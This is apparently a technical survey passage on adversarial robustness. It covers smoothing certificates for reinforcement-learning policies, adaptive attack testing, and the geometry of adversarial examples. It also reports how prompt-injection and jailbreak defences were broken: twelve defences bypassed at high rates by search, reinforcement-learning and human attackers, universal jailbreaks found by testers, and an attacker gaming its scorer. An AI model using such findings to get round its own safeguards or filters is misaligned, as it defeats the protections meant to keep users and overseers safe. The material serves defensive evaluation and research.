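Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on four tasks: Cartpole (balancing a pole), Mountain Car (driving out of a valley), and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. They shortened Pong to a single point, which takes about 100 steps. They had to keep some randomness in the Atari games because otherwise a policy could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore its observations.

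In Cartpole and one-point Pong, the certified reward was higher than the reward undefended policies earned under attack, at least for larger budgets. The smoothed policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bound was loose or their attack was weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The guaranteed minimum reward was lower than the reward the undefended policy earned under attack. The bound allows for one early change ruining everything that follows, but in Pong, play nearly starts over after each point. An attacker needs only six times the budget for one point to use that same budget on each of 36 points, because the squares of the per-point budgets add up to the square of the total. To keep the same guarantee, the policy would have to tolerate six times as much noise.

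### Training for a better certificate

Training with noise doesn't directly maximise the certified reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds a training objective that widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so that noise is less likely to change the choice. A second network learns the task in the ordinary way, and the main network imitates its choices. In one version of Cartpole, this doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains on Atari games were smaller, and training usually took about twice as long.

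The evidence that the wider gap caused the improvement is weak. Over 10,000 Cartpole games, the smallest gap was zero for ordinary noise training and never more than about 0.0002 for CAMP, although the total reward can reach 200. The method also works only when the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions.

Li and colleagues train policies to avoid risk by maximizing roughly the average reward minus a penalty for its variance. This generally raised the certified reward, especially for larger budgets, but too much caution lowered it again. Reducing rare failures might help because, in the formula, raising $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99 improves the guarantee at $B=\sigma$ from 0.74 to 0.91, a much larger gain than in ordinary performance.

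Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, combines smoothing with adversarial training. Four simulated robots share one network and cross an eight-by-eight grid, each seeing only the cells around it. The attacker alters the numbers that represent those cells. Ahmed first trained the network on altered observations, then continued training with an extra term that rewards a larger certified radius for each action. Another version learned from a trained policy's recorded moves instead of its own:

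| Training | Success without attack | Average over 21 attacks | Worst attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial, then with the radius term | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Radius term, learning from recorded moves | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest certified radius was the worst at its task. A certificate for a single action guarantees only that the action won't change, even if it is a bad one. This policy had learned to act consistently in the recorded situations, but its own actions led to situations the recordings didn't cover.

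The radius term may not explain the improvement in the third row either, since the average radius hardly changed. That stage also included more training, more altered observations and a larger entropy bonus. The attacks may also have been too weak. A one-step attack cut the ordinary policy's success to 2.5%, but a ten-step attack of the same size, which should be at least as strong, left it at 72.5% even after five tries from different starting points.

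None of these certificates applies to the policies Ahmed would deploy, because those policies act without noise. Adding the noise needed for the guarantee lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65%. Even with that noise, the certified radius would be too small to cover the attacks in the test. Each robot observes 75 numbers, and changing each by 0.2 makes a total change of $0.2\sqrt{75}\approx1.73$, about 12 times the average radius in the third row.

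### How guarantees shrink with dimension

The same calculation limits certificates for any policy with many inputs. If an adversary changes each of $d$ numbers by $e$, the length of the whole change is $e\sqrt d$. A certified radius of $R$ therefore covers a change of at most $R/\sqrt d$ to every number. With the radius of 0.33 from the earlier example:

| | 10 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
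| $\sqrt d$ | 3.2 | 316 |
| Largest guaranteed change to every input | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The guarantee is 100 times smaller for the larger input. If the inputs are pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level grey scale.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that changing the type of noise doesn't solve this. They consider the $\ell_q$ norm, $(\sum_i|\epsilon_i|^q)^{1/q}$, which depends more on the largest individual changes as $q$ grows. For a broad class of noise distributions and $q>2$, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as

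$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2-1/q}}.$$

As $q$ goes to infinity, the norm becomes the largest change to any one number, and the rate becomes $1/\sqrt d$, which Gaussian noise already achieves.

The $\ell_2$ radius itself need not shrink as the dimension $d$ grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on it that contains a factor of $1/\sqrt d$, but for Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$, the rest of the bound grows as $\sqrt d$, so the two roughly cancel.

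*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) attributes to Cohen's team the argument that defenders can also use more noise on larger inputs. This is plausible for a high-resolution photograph, where a network can average neighbouring pixels, but less so for 100,000 unrelated measurements, which would need 100 times as much noise as 10 measurements to keep the same guarantee.

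For a policy, the budget has to cover every input at every step. In one-point Pong, 100 frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain about 700,000 numbers. Wang and colleagues saw the clearest gains in Pong for budgets up to about 64 grey levels. With that budget, an adversary could change one pixel in one frame by 64 levels, or every pixel in every frame by less than a tenth of a level.

### Attacks outside the budget

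Policy smoothing assumes that the adversary changes only what the defender observes, so its certificate doesn't protect against another player's actions. The blocker that beat the simulated runner by lying on the ground changed the actual state of the game, and its body could trip the runner even if the runner observed nothing unusual.

Many changes to observations are also too large for the budget. A white sticker that covers 100 black pixels makes a change of length 10 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. The largest Pong budget above is 0.25 on that scale, 40 times smaller. The sticker or a slight turn of the camera may seem minor to a person, but either can change many pixels by large amounts.

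### Certificates for language models

Text is harder still, because adding 0.2 to a word has no meaning. A developer can add Gaussian noise to the numerical vectors that represent words inside a model. The certificate then covers small movements of those vectors, but replacing one word with another may move a vector much further.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) combines adversarial training with randomised smoothing in a medical model that takes images and text. It samples answers under Gaussian noise, takes a majority vote and certifies a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_L)$, where $p_L$ is a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most common answer. The guarantee comes from the smoothing, because the adversarial training only approximates the worst change to the input. The guarantee shows that the answer is stable under small numerical changes, but not that it is medically correct or would stay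 the same if the question were reworded.

Smoothing can also apply to the reward model that scores a language model's answers during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the choice between two answers as a two-way classification, so it can use the certified radius. A guarantee on that choice would not cover the trained language model's behavior under attack.

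A certificate for text could instead measure an attack by how many words it changes. Suppose a filter classifies a random sample of a web page's words, where each word has a 5% chance of being included, and flags a harmful page in 90% of samples. If an attacker replaces five words, the sample misses all five with probability $0.95^5\approx77\%$. Those samples are the same as they would have been without the attack, so the attacker can lower the flagging rate by at most 23 percentage points, to 67%. A majority vote over many samples would still flag the page.

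With 50 replaced words, the sample misses them all only 8% of the time, so the guarantee disappears. Sampling fewer words would extend the guarantee to more replacements, but a filter given one word in 20 may already struggle to recognise a harmful page. The calculation also requires a limit on how many words the attacker can change, and there is no such limit when the attacker owns the page.

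## Testing with an attacker that adapts

Where nobody can prove a useful bound, as with a web page that the attacker owns, developers have to find out how robust a policy is by attacking it. Let $W$ be the defender's chance of success against the worst adversary in a stated class $\mathcal A$, and let $\hat\pi_a$ be the strongest attacker that a tester has found in that class. If a certificate guarantees a success rate of at least $L$, then

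$$L\;\le\;W=\min_{\pi_a\in\mathcal A}\Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi_d,\pi_a)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi_d,\hat\pi_a).$$

The test may miss the strongest attack, so it can only overstate the defender's worst-case performance. The attacker's measured gain is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and an attack may fail only because the search was weak.

The policy in the earlier example succeeds when a noisy number lands within $1.96\sigma$ of its true value. Against an adversary that can shift the number by up to $\sigma$, its certificate guarantees a success rate of 74%, and its true worst-case rate is 83%. A tester who shifted the number by only half that much would measure 92%, and could conclude only that the worst case lies between 74% and 92%.

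The true robustness lies between the two figures only if both refer to the same policy, the same class of adversary and the same measure of success. Large language models usually have no certificate against jailbreaks or prompt injection, so the lower figure is zero and the test result is the only evidence of their robustness.

### Trained best responses in games

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how close a trained attacker comes to a perfect one. They froze a player and trained an opponent against it, using a neural network and tree search. The opponent couldn't see the frozen player's cards, but it could look up the player's action probabilities and infer which cards the player probably held. In Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, which are small enough to calculate a perfect attacker's winnings exactly, the trained opponents won between 86% and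 97% of that amount.

In a much larger poker game, the researchers used simple opponents whose exploitability they could work out by hand:

| Frozen player | Share found by the trained attacker | Share found by an older attack using poker rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 99% | 65% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |

A tester who ran only one of these attacks would have missed about a third of the exploitability of one of the players.

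Ordinary matches can miss even more of a policy's weakness. A program close to equilibrium won only 30% of what a perfect attacker could have won from a weak Leduc player, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to find and exploit an opponent's mistakes.

In chess, the trained attacker beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but none of the versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. Repeating the experiment gave similar results, so rerunning the same search may not be enough to find a flaw.

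In Go, the attacker learned to beat the program no matter how long the program searched, though finding the exploit took longer when the program searched longer. The exploit relied on computer scoring, which counts dead stones that human players would have removed. Whether this flaw matters depends on the rules under which the program will be used.

These experiments used 68 specialised chips for a day, so the method makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible. Timbers and colleagues suggest reporting how much training an attacker needs as well as how much it wins. In theory, a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but it is much harder to beat.

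### Broken defences for image classifiers

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found this problem in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Some defences included steps with no usable gradient, some randomised the gradient, and others chained so many computations that it became too small or too large to use.

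The researchers knew the weights but not the random draws. Where a step had no usable gradient, they used the real defence in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass. They averaged over random draws and rewrote long computations in a form with a stable gradient. The resulting attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is getting stuck:

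- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds a successful input where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes doesn't raise the success rate to 100%.

Ahmed's attacks on grid robots showed the first sign. But a defence that passes all five checks may still obfuscate its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Their paper focuses on defences that add noise.

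By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of all 13 defences they examined. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others had used an attack that maximised a score that didn't track real success, so even finding the highest possible score might not have broken the defence.

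Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the original tests did, but tailored them to each defence. They also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

Adversarial training is still the main defense that holds up against attackers that adapt. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as robust in tests, but says that it scales poorly, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

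### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues applied the same lesson to language models. Their attacks all repeat a cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and improving on them. They used four families:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal calculations to choose replacement words. The researchers found these unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
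- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking language model. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case.
- **Search** asks a language model to rewrite promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes.

The automated attacks gave these results:

| Defence | How it works | Test | Attack success |
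|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Agent tasks | 99% (search) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Agent tasks | 95% (search) |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | Harmful requests | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradient) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Harmful requests | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
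| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Forcing a set phrase | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Agent tasks | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Agent tasks | 90% (search) |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Agent tasks | 94% (search) |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Agent tasks | 71% (search) |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Agent tasks | 90% (search) |
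| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a model repeating a secret | Swapping one task for another | Bypassed in every case (reinforcement learning) |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Agent tasks | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design (search) |

(Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON protected Llama 3.3 70B.)

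The results in the table can't be ranked against each other because the attacks, tasks and attackers' access differed. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and mostly kept the original paper's benchmark, so some attacks had to make a model print a set phrase while others had to make an agent leak data. The gradient attack needed the model's internals, and the search attack on filters used their confidence scores. The contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defence was present.

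How well a defence works also depends on the model it is used with. Spotlighting failed in 99% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 47% with GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard looks like the best filter, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the contestants, since hundreds of them may have tried a combination that the search tried once. Three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

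Automatic scoring was another source of error. One attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so its score was a poor measure of the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The 12 defences don't include systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attack would be bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a page before it can decide what to do.

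Later tests had similar results. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and tested eight defences on 13 datasets. None of the leading defences both resisted the attacks and stayed useful. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that evolved its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter had a narrower task than the models, because it only had to block certain secrets.

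### How to run an adaptive test

A good test starts with a written claim that names the adversary's goal, access, number of attempts and computing budget. The tester then works through these steps:

1. **Freeze the whole defence.** This includes the weights, standing instructions, filters and sampling settings. The security company F5 reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier, so tests from June and July faced different defences.
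2. **Give the tester at least the adversary's access.** The tester should also know how the defence works, as MELON's results show.
3. **Check that the attack works without the defence.** An attack that fails against an undefended model can't show that the defence helped.
4. **Train fresh attackers from several starting points.** They should use different methods as well as different random seeds. In Go, only new attackers exposed the final defender's weakness. *AutoPI* (2026) adds that leaving out one technique can make a defence look too strong, however well the attacker adapts the techniques it does use.
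5. **Add human testers.** They should know about the defence and have time to learn from failed attempts.
6. **Vary the budget.** Report success after, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the compute or working hours spent. A single figure hides whether success is still rising.
7. **Check the successes by hand and measure ordinary performance.** Nasr's results show the need for both.

The curve in step 6 can level off because the attacker has no new attacks to try. Nasr's search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, although people could still break some of the cases where it had failed. A large trained attacker such as GPT-Red can do much of the testing, but a defender trained against it also needs to be tested with an attacker that wasn't used in its training.

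### Testing with more access than the adversary

A tester who can read the weights may find in an hour a weakness that would take an outsider months to find. Extra access also lets testers see what would happen if the weights leaked. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025 with access the public doesn't have, including access to versions of the models trained only to be helpful.

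If a white-box attack produces text that also works through the public interface, the real adversary can use it too. The only open question is whether the adversary could find it, and how much effort that would take. The tester should therefore replay each successful attack using only the access the adversary would have.

A test overstates the danger if its attacker has options that the real adversary lacks, such as changing activations or seeing the defender's current random draw before moving. It also overstates the danger if testers switch off safeguards that would be active in use, or allow thousands of attempts when the provider would block the account after ten.

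A failed attack doesn't prove safety either, even when the attacker has more access than the real adversary. A perfect attacker with extra access would do at least as much damage as the real adversary, but a trained attacker may use the extra information badly. In Nasr's tests, the gradient attack had the most access but did slightly worse against RPO than reinforcement learning did.

### Independent tests of deployed models in 2026

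The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI compared four models in July (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Testers combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks per model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

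| Model | Found by random attacks | Found by expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found for about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found for about $14,200 |

Expert-guided attacks produced far more jailbreaks than random attacks in half as many attempts, so testing with random attacks alone would have made Gemini look fairly secure. FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

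The UK AI Security Institute, however, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks it received, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested the released model with known techniques, while the institute's experts developed new attacks on earlier versions.

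The institute also spent six hours developing a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. It is therefore unknown whether the updated system would take longer to break.

These tests often use both people and programs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's team sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave dangerous instructions it had first refused to give.

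When every system eventually fails, the time needed to break it is a useful measure. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. But hours of expert work are hard to compare between teams, and once a jailbreak is published, other attackers don't need to spend time finding it.

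### Accepting or rejecting a robustness claim

One verified success within the stated limits disproves a claim that no such attack exists. A claim about a success rate needs more evidence either way. There is good reason to reject it, or at least to withhold judgement, if:

- the testers used only static attacks, or attacks designed for another defence;
- the testers had less access or fewer attempts than the adversary in the claim;
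- the attack shows signs of getting stuck, or fails without the defence too;
- the developer changed the defence after the test;
- the report leaves out the number of attempts, the compute or the effect on ordinary use.

A claim that passes these checks deserves acceptance only for the attackers, tasks and budgets in the test.

Suppose a developer reports that an agent resisted all 300 attacks. Let each trial be a complete attack on a new, randomly chosen task, with up to 100 queries. If the true success rate per trial is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate that the result leaves possible at 95% confidence satisfies

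$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.01.$$

The result therefore fits a success rate of up to about 1%. (For $n$ trials without a success, the limit is roughly $3/n$.)

The trials have to be independent. If the developer made 30 attempts on each of 10 tasks, and the outcome depends mostly on the task, the test is closer to 10 trials than to 300. Zero successes in 10 trials leaves an attack success rate of 26% possible.

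The same arithmetic applies to costs. FAR.AI concludes from its failed searches that finding a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs more than $14,200. If successes turn up at a steady rate as spending rises, a failed search of that size shows only that the average cost is at least about $4,700, at 95% confidence, because a search can easily fail through bad luck.

These limits apply only to the attacker that was tested. Nasr's team ran a static attack on GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, in 80 agent tasks, and it never succeeded. If the tasks are treated as independent, the formula gives an upper limit of 3.7% on that attack's success rate. The search attack succeeded in 75% of the cases.

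## Carrying results from small continuous tasks to large deployed models

The strongest guarantees for learned policies come from small tasks. The theory of when to reveal a hidden target covers a few bodies moving in a plane, and the proofs about added noise work best with few inputs. A language-model agent that reads web pages is a very different policy, so a developer needs to know which of these results apply to it.

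### Assumptions behind the small tasks

The differential games of Ghimire and colleagues have the most exact conditions. One is that the state must change smoothly, so they had to soften the tackles in their football model. A tool call that deletes a file doesn't meet this condition, because it changes the state abruptly.

| Assumption | Small tasks | Web-reading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Few dimensions | Eight numbers for the state of the homing game; 15 or 24 for an opponent's joints in simulated wrestling | Thousands of tokens, each from a large vocabulary |
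| Known dynamics | Equations that a program can differentiate | Websites, tools and users that change without notice, though developers can imitate some of them |
| A measurable distance between inputs | A change of at most $\epsilon$ to each number | None that tracks meaning: one added "not" can reverse an instruction |
| Opposed payoffs | One side's gain is the other's loss | Only partly |
| Few private types | Two targets or two plays | Any request, file or password the user might have |
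| Cheap repeated play | Millions of steps in a few hours | Cheap for an attacker with an account, expensive for a developer who trains against attacks |
| Both sides see each other's actions | Yes | The attacker may never learn what the agent did |

If the payoffs aren't opposed, a developer can still plan for an attacker who only wants to do harm, and the resulting minimum reward is valid. The lack of a distance measure is more serious, because a certificate needs some limit on what the attacker can change. With thousands of possible secrets, the bound on mixed actions that made the football game solvable would save little work.

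A developer can restore some of the assumptions by narrowing the agent's job. For example, if the agent can only choose one of four replies to a customer, the developer can list all of its actions.

### Attacks on four simulated robot games

The robot experiments of Gleave and colleagues need fewer assumptions, because their adversaries learn by trial and error and don't have to know the equations of motion. The experiments used four two-player games. In one, You Shall Not Pass, a blocker beat a runner by lying on the ground. The others were a penalty shoot-out between humanoids, sumo wrestling between humanoids, and sumo wrestling between four-legged "ants".

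The victims came from an earlier project, which had trained them by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps against one frozen victim and received a reward only at the end of each game. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

| Game | What the adversary learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | To lie in a contorted posture | Won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker |
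| Penalty shoot-out | To keep goal without standing up | Beat most victims more often than ordinary goalkeepers did |
| Sumo, humanoids | To kneel in the middle of the ring | One victim fell over in 88% of games; the adversary won 62% and 45% against the other two |
| Sumo, ants | No reliable exploit | Did poorly |

A humanoid wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary couldn't lie down as it did in the first two games. Against the second and third wrestlers, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents did.

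The adversaries might have won just by behaving in ways the victims had never seen. To check, the team tested one opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. These won 30–50% of penalty shoot-outs but less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, so in those two games the adversary had to find particular kinds of unfamiliar behaviour that made the victim lose. The victims' activations differed most from those in normal play when they faced the adversary, although a random opponent produced activations that were almost as unusual.

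The runner did much better against the adversarial blocker when it couldn't see the blocker's position, and the other games showed a similar trend. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. But these networks hadn't learned when to ignore their opponent's position.

Gleave's team then retrained the runner. Training it only against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. Training it against both gave the same protection, and the ordinary blocker's win rate rose only from 48% to 57%. New adversaries trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first one had. They won by tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. The retraining may therefore have removed one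 kind of confusion but left the runner open to a more physical attack.

### Ants, humanoids and other explanations

Gleave's team suspected that a policy becomes easier to attack as the adversary controls more of the numbers the policy observes. A humanoid opponent's joint positions make up 24 of those numbers, and an ant's make up 15. The attack did much better against humanoids, as the team had predicted.

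The comparison doesn't isolate dimension, because the two bodies differ in other ways. An ant has four legs and is hard to knock over, so a confused ant may stay upright while a confused humanoid falls. A humanoid adversary can also strike poses that an ant can't. The comparison has only two values of dimension, with three humanoid and four ant victims. Results for the three humanoids ranged from 45% to 88% even though they all had the same dimension.

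*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an online account of a re-implementation, gives similar results. Its adversaries beat none of the ants and won 70%, 12% and 36% of games against three humanoid wrestlers. This makes the difference between ants and humanoids more credible, but the re-implementation uses the same bodies, so we can't tell from it whether dimension is the cause.

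A later experiment shows that the attack doesn't need many dimensions. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a robot and a simulated human on opposite sides of a road that neither could cross. The robot had to carry two boxes to a cart. It saw the full state, a dozen numbers, and the human could affect it only by being seen.

Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who moved at random, and all five came close to the maximum score of 6. They then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. Some of these reduced a robot's average score by as much as 126%, which is possible because a penalty for wasted time can make the score negative. The robots usually failed by freezing when the human loitered near the edge of the map. Some adversaries also lowered the scores of robots they hadn't trained against, in one case by 6.05 points.

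The cause may have been narrow training. A human who takes random steps covers little ground, so the robots had probably seldom encountered one near the edge. When Lim and Soh kept the number of dimensions the same but trained new robots with a human who walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, every robot averaged at least 5.27 against every adversary in the test. It isn't clear from the paper whether those adversaries were retrained against the new robots, which matters a great deal given the Go results.

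A result from Go suggests the same thing, though less strongly. Tseng and colleagues found that their vision-transformer program misjudged rings of stones even on an 11-by-11 board, which has a third as many points as the full board.

### Why errors can be close in high dimensions

Dimension could still matter for larger inputs, possibly for geometric reasons. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, one network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A search still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Below 100 dimensions the search found no mistakes, though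 some may have existed.

The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. In high dimensions, nearly all points therefore lie close to any given equator. To keep its mistakes as far as possible from the other points, a classifier would have to gather them in a single cap around one pole. But if the cap covers 1% of the sphere, its edge is only about $2.33/\sqrt n$ from the equator. In general, for accuracy $p$, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

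$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

however the classifier works. With 99% accuracy, this is 0.23 in 100 dimensions and 0.023 in 10,000. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles both distances.

If the formula applied to wrestling robots, going from 15 to 24 dimensions would bring the nearest mistake about a fifth closer. That change seems too small to explain why the attack failed against ants but often beat humanoids.

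The formula applies only to classifiers that make mistakes. Gilmer's team trained another network with a structure that suited the problem. When trained on 50 million points, it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on one million instead, it still made no mistakes in random tests, but its boundary was wrong along more than half of the 500 axes.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a limit that covers perfect classifiers too. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Take a class of images whose probability density is never above $U$, and a classifier that gives that label to at most half the cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already, or an attacker can change its label with a change of length $\epsilon$, with probability at least

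$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

(Shafahi's paper prints $2\pi$ in the exponent, but its own lemma gives $\pi$.)

If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, then $U=1$ and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so a change of that length could alter each number by about 5 levels out of 255.

### Real data do not fill the space

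Photographs occupy a tiny part of that cube, since most points in it look like static, and this greatly weakens the limit. Suppose a class fills a slightly smaller cube, with sides 0.9 long instead of 1. Its share of the volume is $0.9^{3072}$, or about $10^{-141}$, so $U$ is about $10^{141}$. The formula then gives no guarantee until $\epsilon$ reaches about 10, which is equivalent to changing every number by 46 grey levels.

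*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate on small parts of the space, and that a stronger form of concentration guarantees one. It constructs such a classifier for data near low-dimensional flat surfaces, assuming noise-free training data. It is unknown whether ordinary photographs meet the stronger condition.

Shafahi's team tested the role of dimension by enlarging images of handwritten digits, turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible classifier is no easier to fool on the large images than on the small ones if the size of the allowed change grows in proportion to the image's width. Ordinary networks were still easier to fool on the larger images. With adversarial training, doubling the image's width doubled the size of the change the networks could withstand, which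 is consistent with the proof.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of inputs (3,136 and 3,072). The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several sizes, so the same scenes appeared at different resolutions. Attacks were easier at higher resolutions for every kind of network they tested, including ones designed to be robust. But each class of images also took up an exponentially smaller share of the space as resolution rose, which violates the assumption behind Shafahi's limit. The researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or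 the networks' design makes higher-resolution images easier to attack. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that geometry alone probably can't explain real attacks.

Malekzadeh Goradel's team found that forcing a particular wrong label took only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label, and that the difference shrank as images got larger. An attacker who hijacks an agent usually wants a particular action, so the same effect in language models would be worrying. But these results concern small numerical changes to photographs, and text can't be changed by such small amounts.

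### Model size, training and reasoning time

Research on language models has mostly varied model size and compute, not input dimension. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe et al. (2024) attacked open models of different sizes on text-classification tasks. Without adversarial training, larger models were slightly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably. For the same compute, adversarial training improved robustness much more than increasing model size did. Larger models also learned more from adversarial training, adapting faster and better to modified attacks. When attacker and defender both used more compute, the attacker gained an advantage in some settings and neither side did in others.

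A model can also use more compute for each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering. Many attacks then succeeded less often, in some cases almost never, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against them. There were important exceptions, and the team also found new attacks on the reasoning itself.

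Longer search also made attacks in Go less successful but did not eliminate them. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, most attacks on the model's computer use still succeeded within 200 attempts despite extended reasoning.

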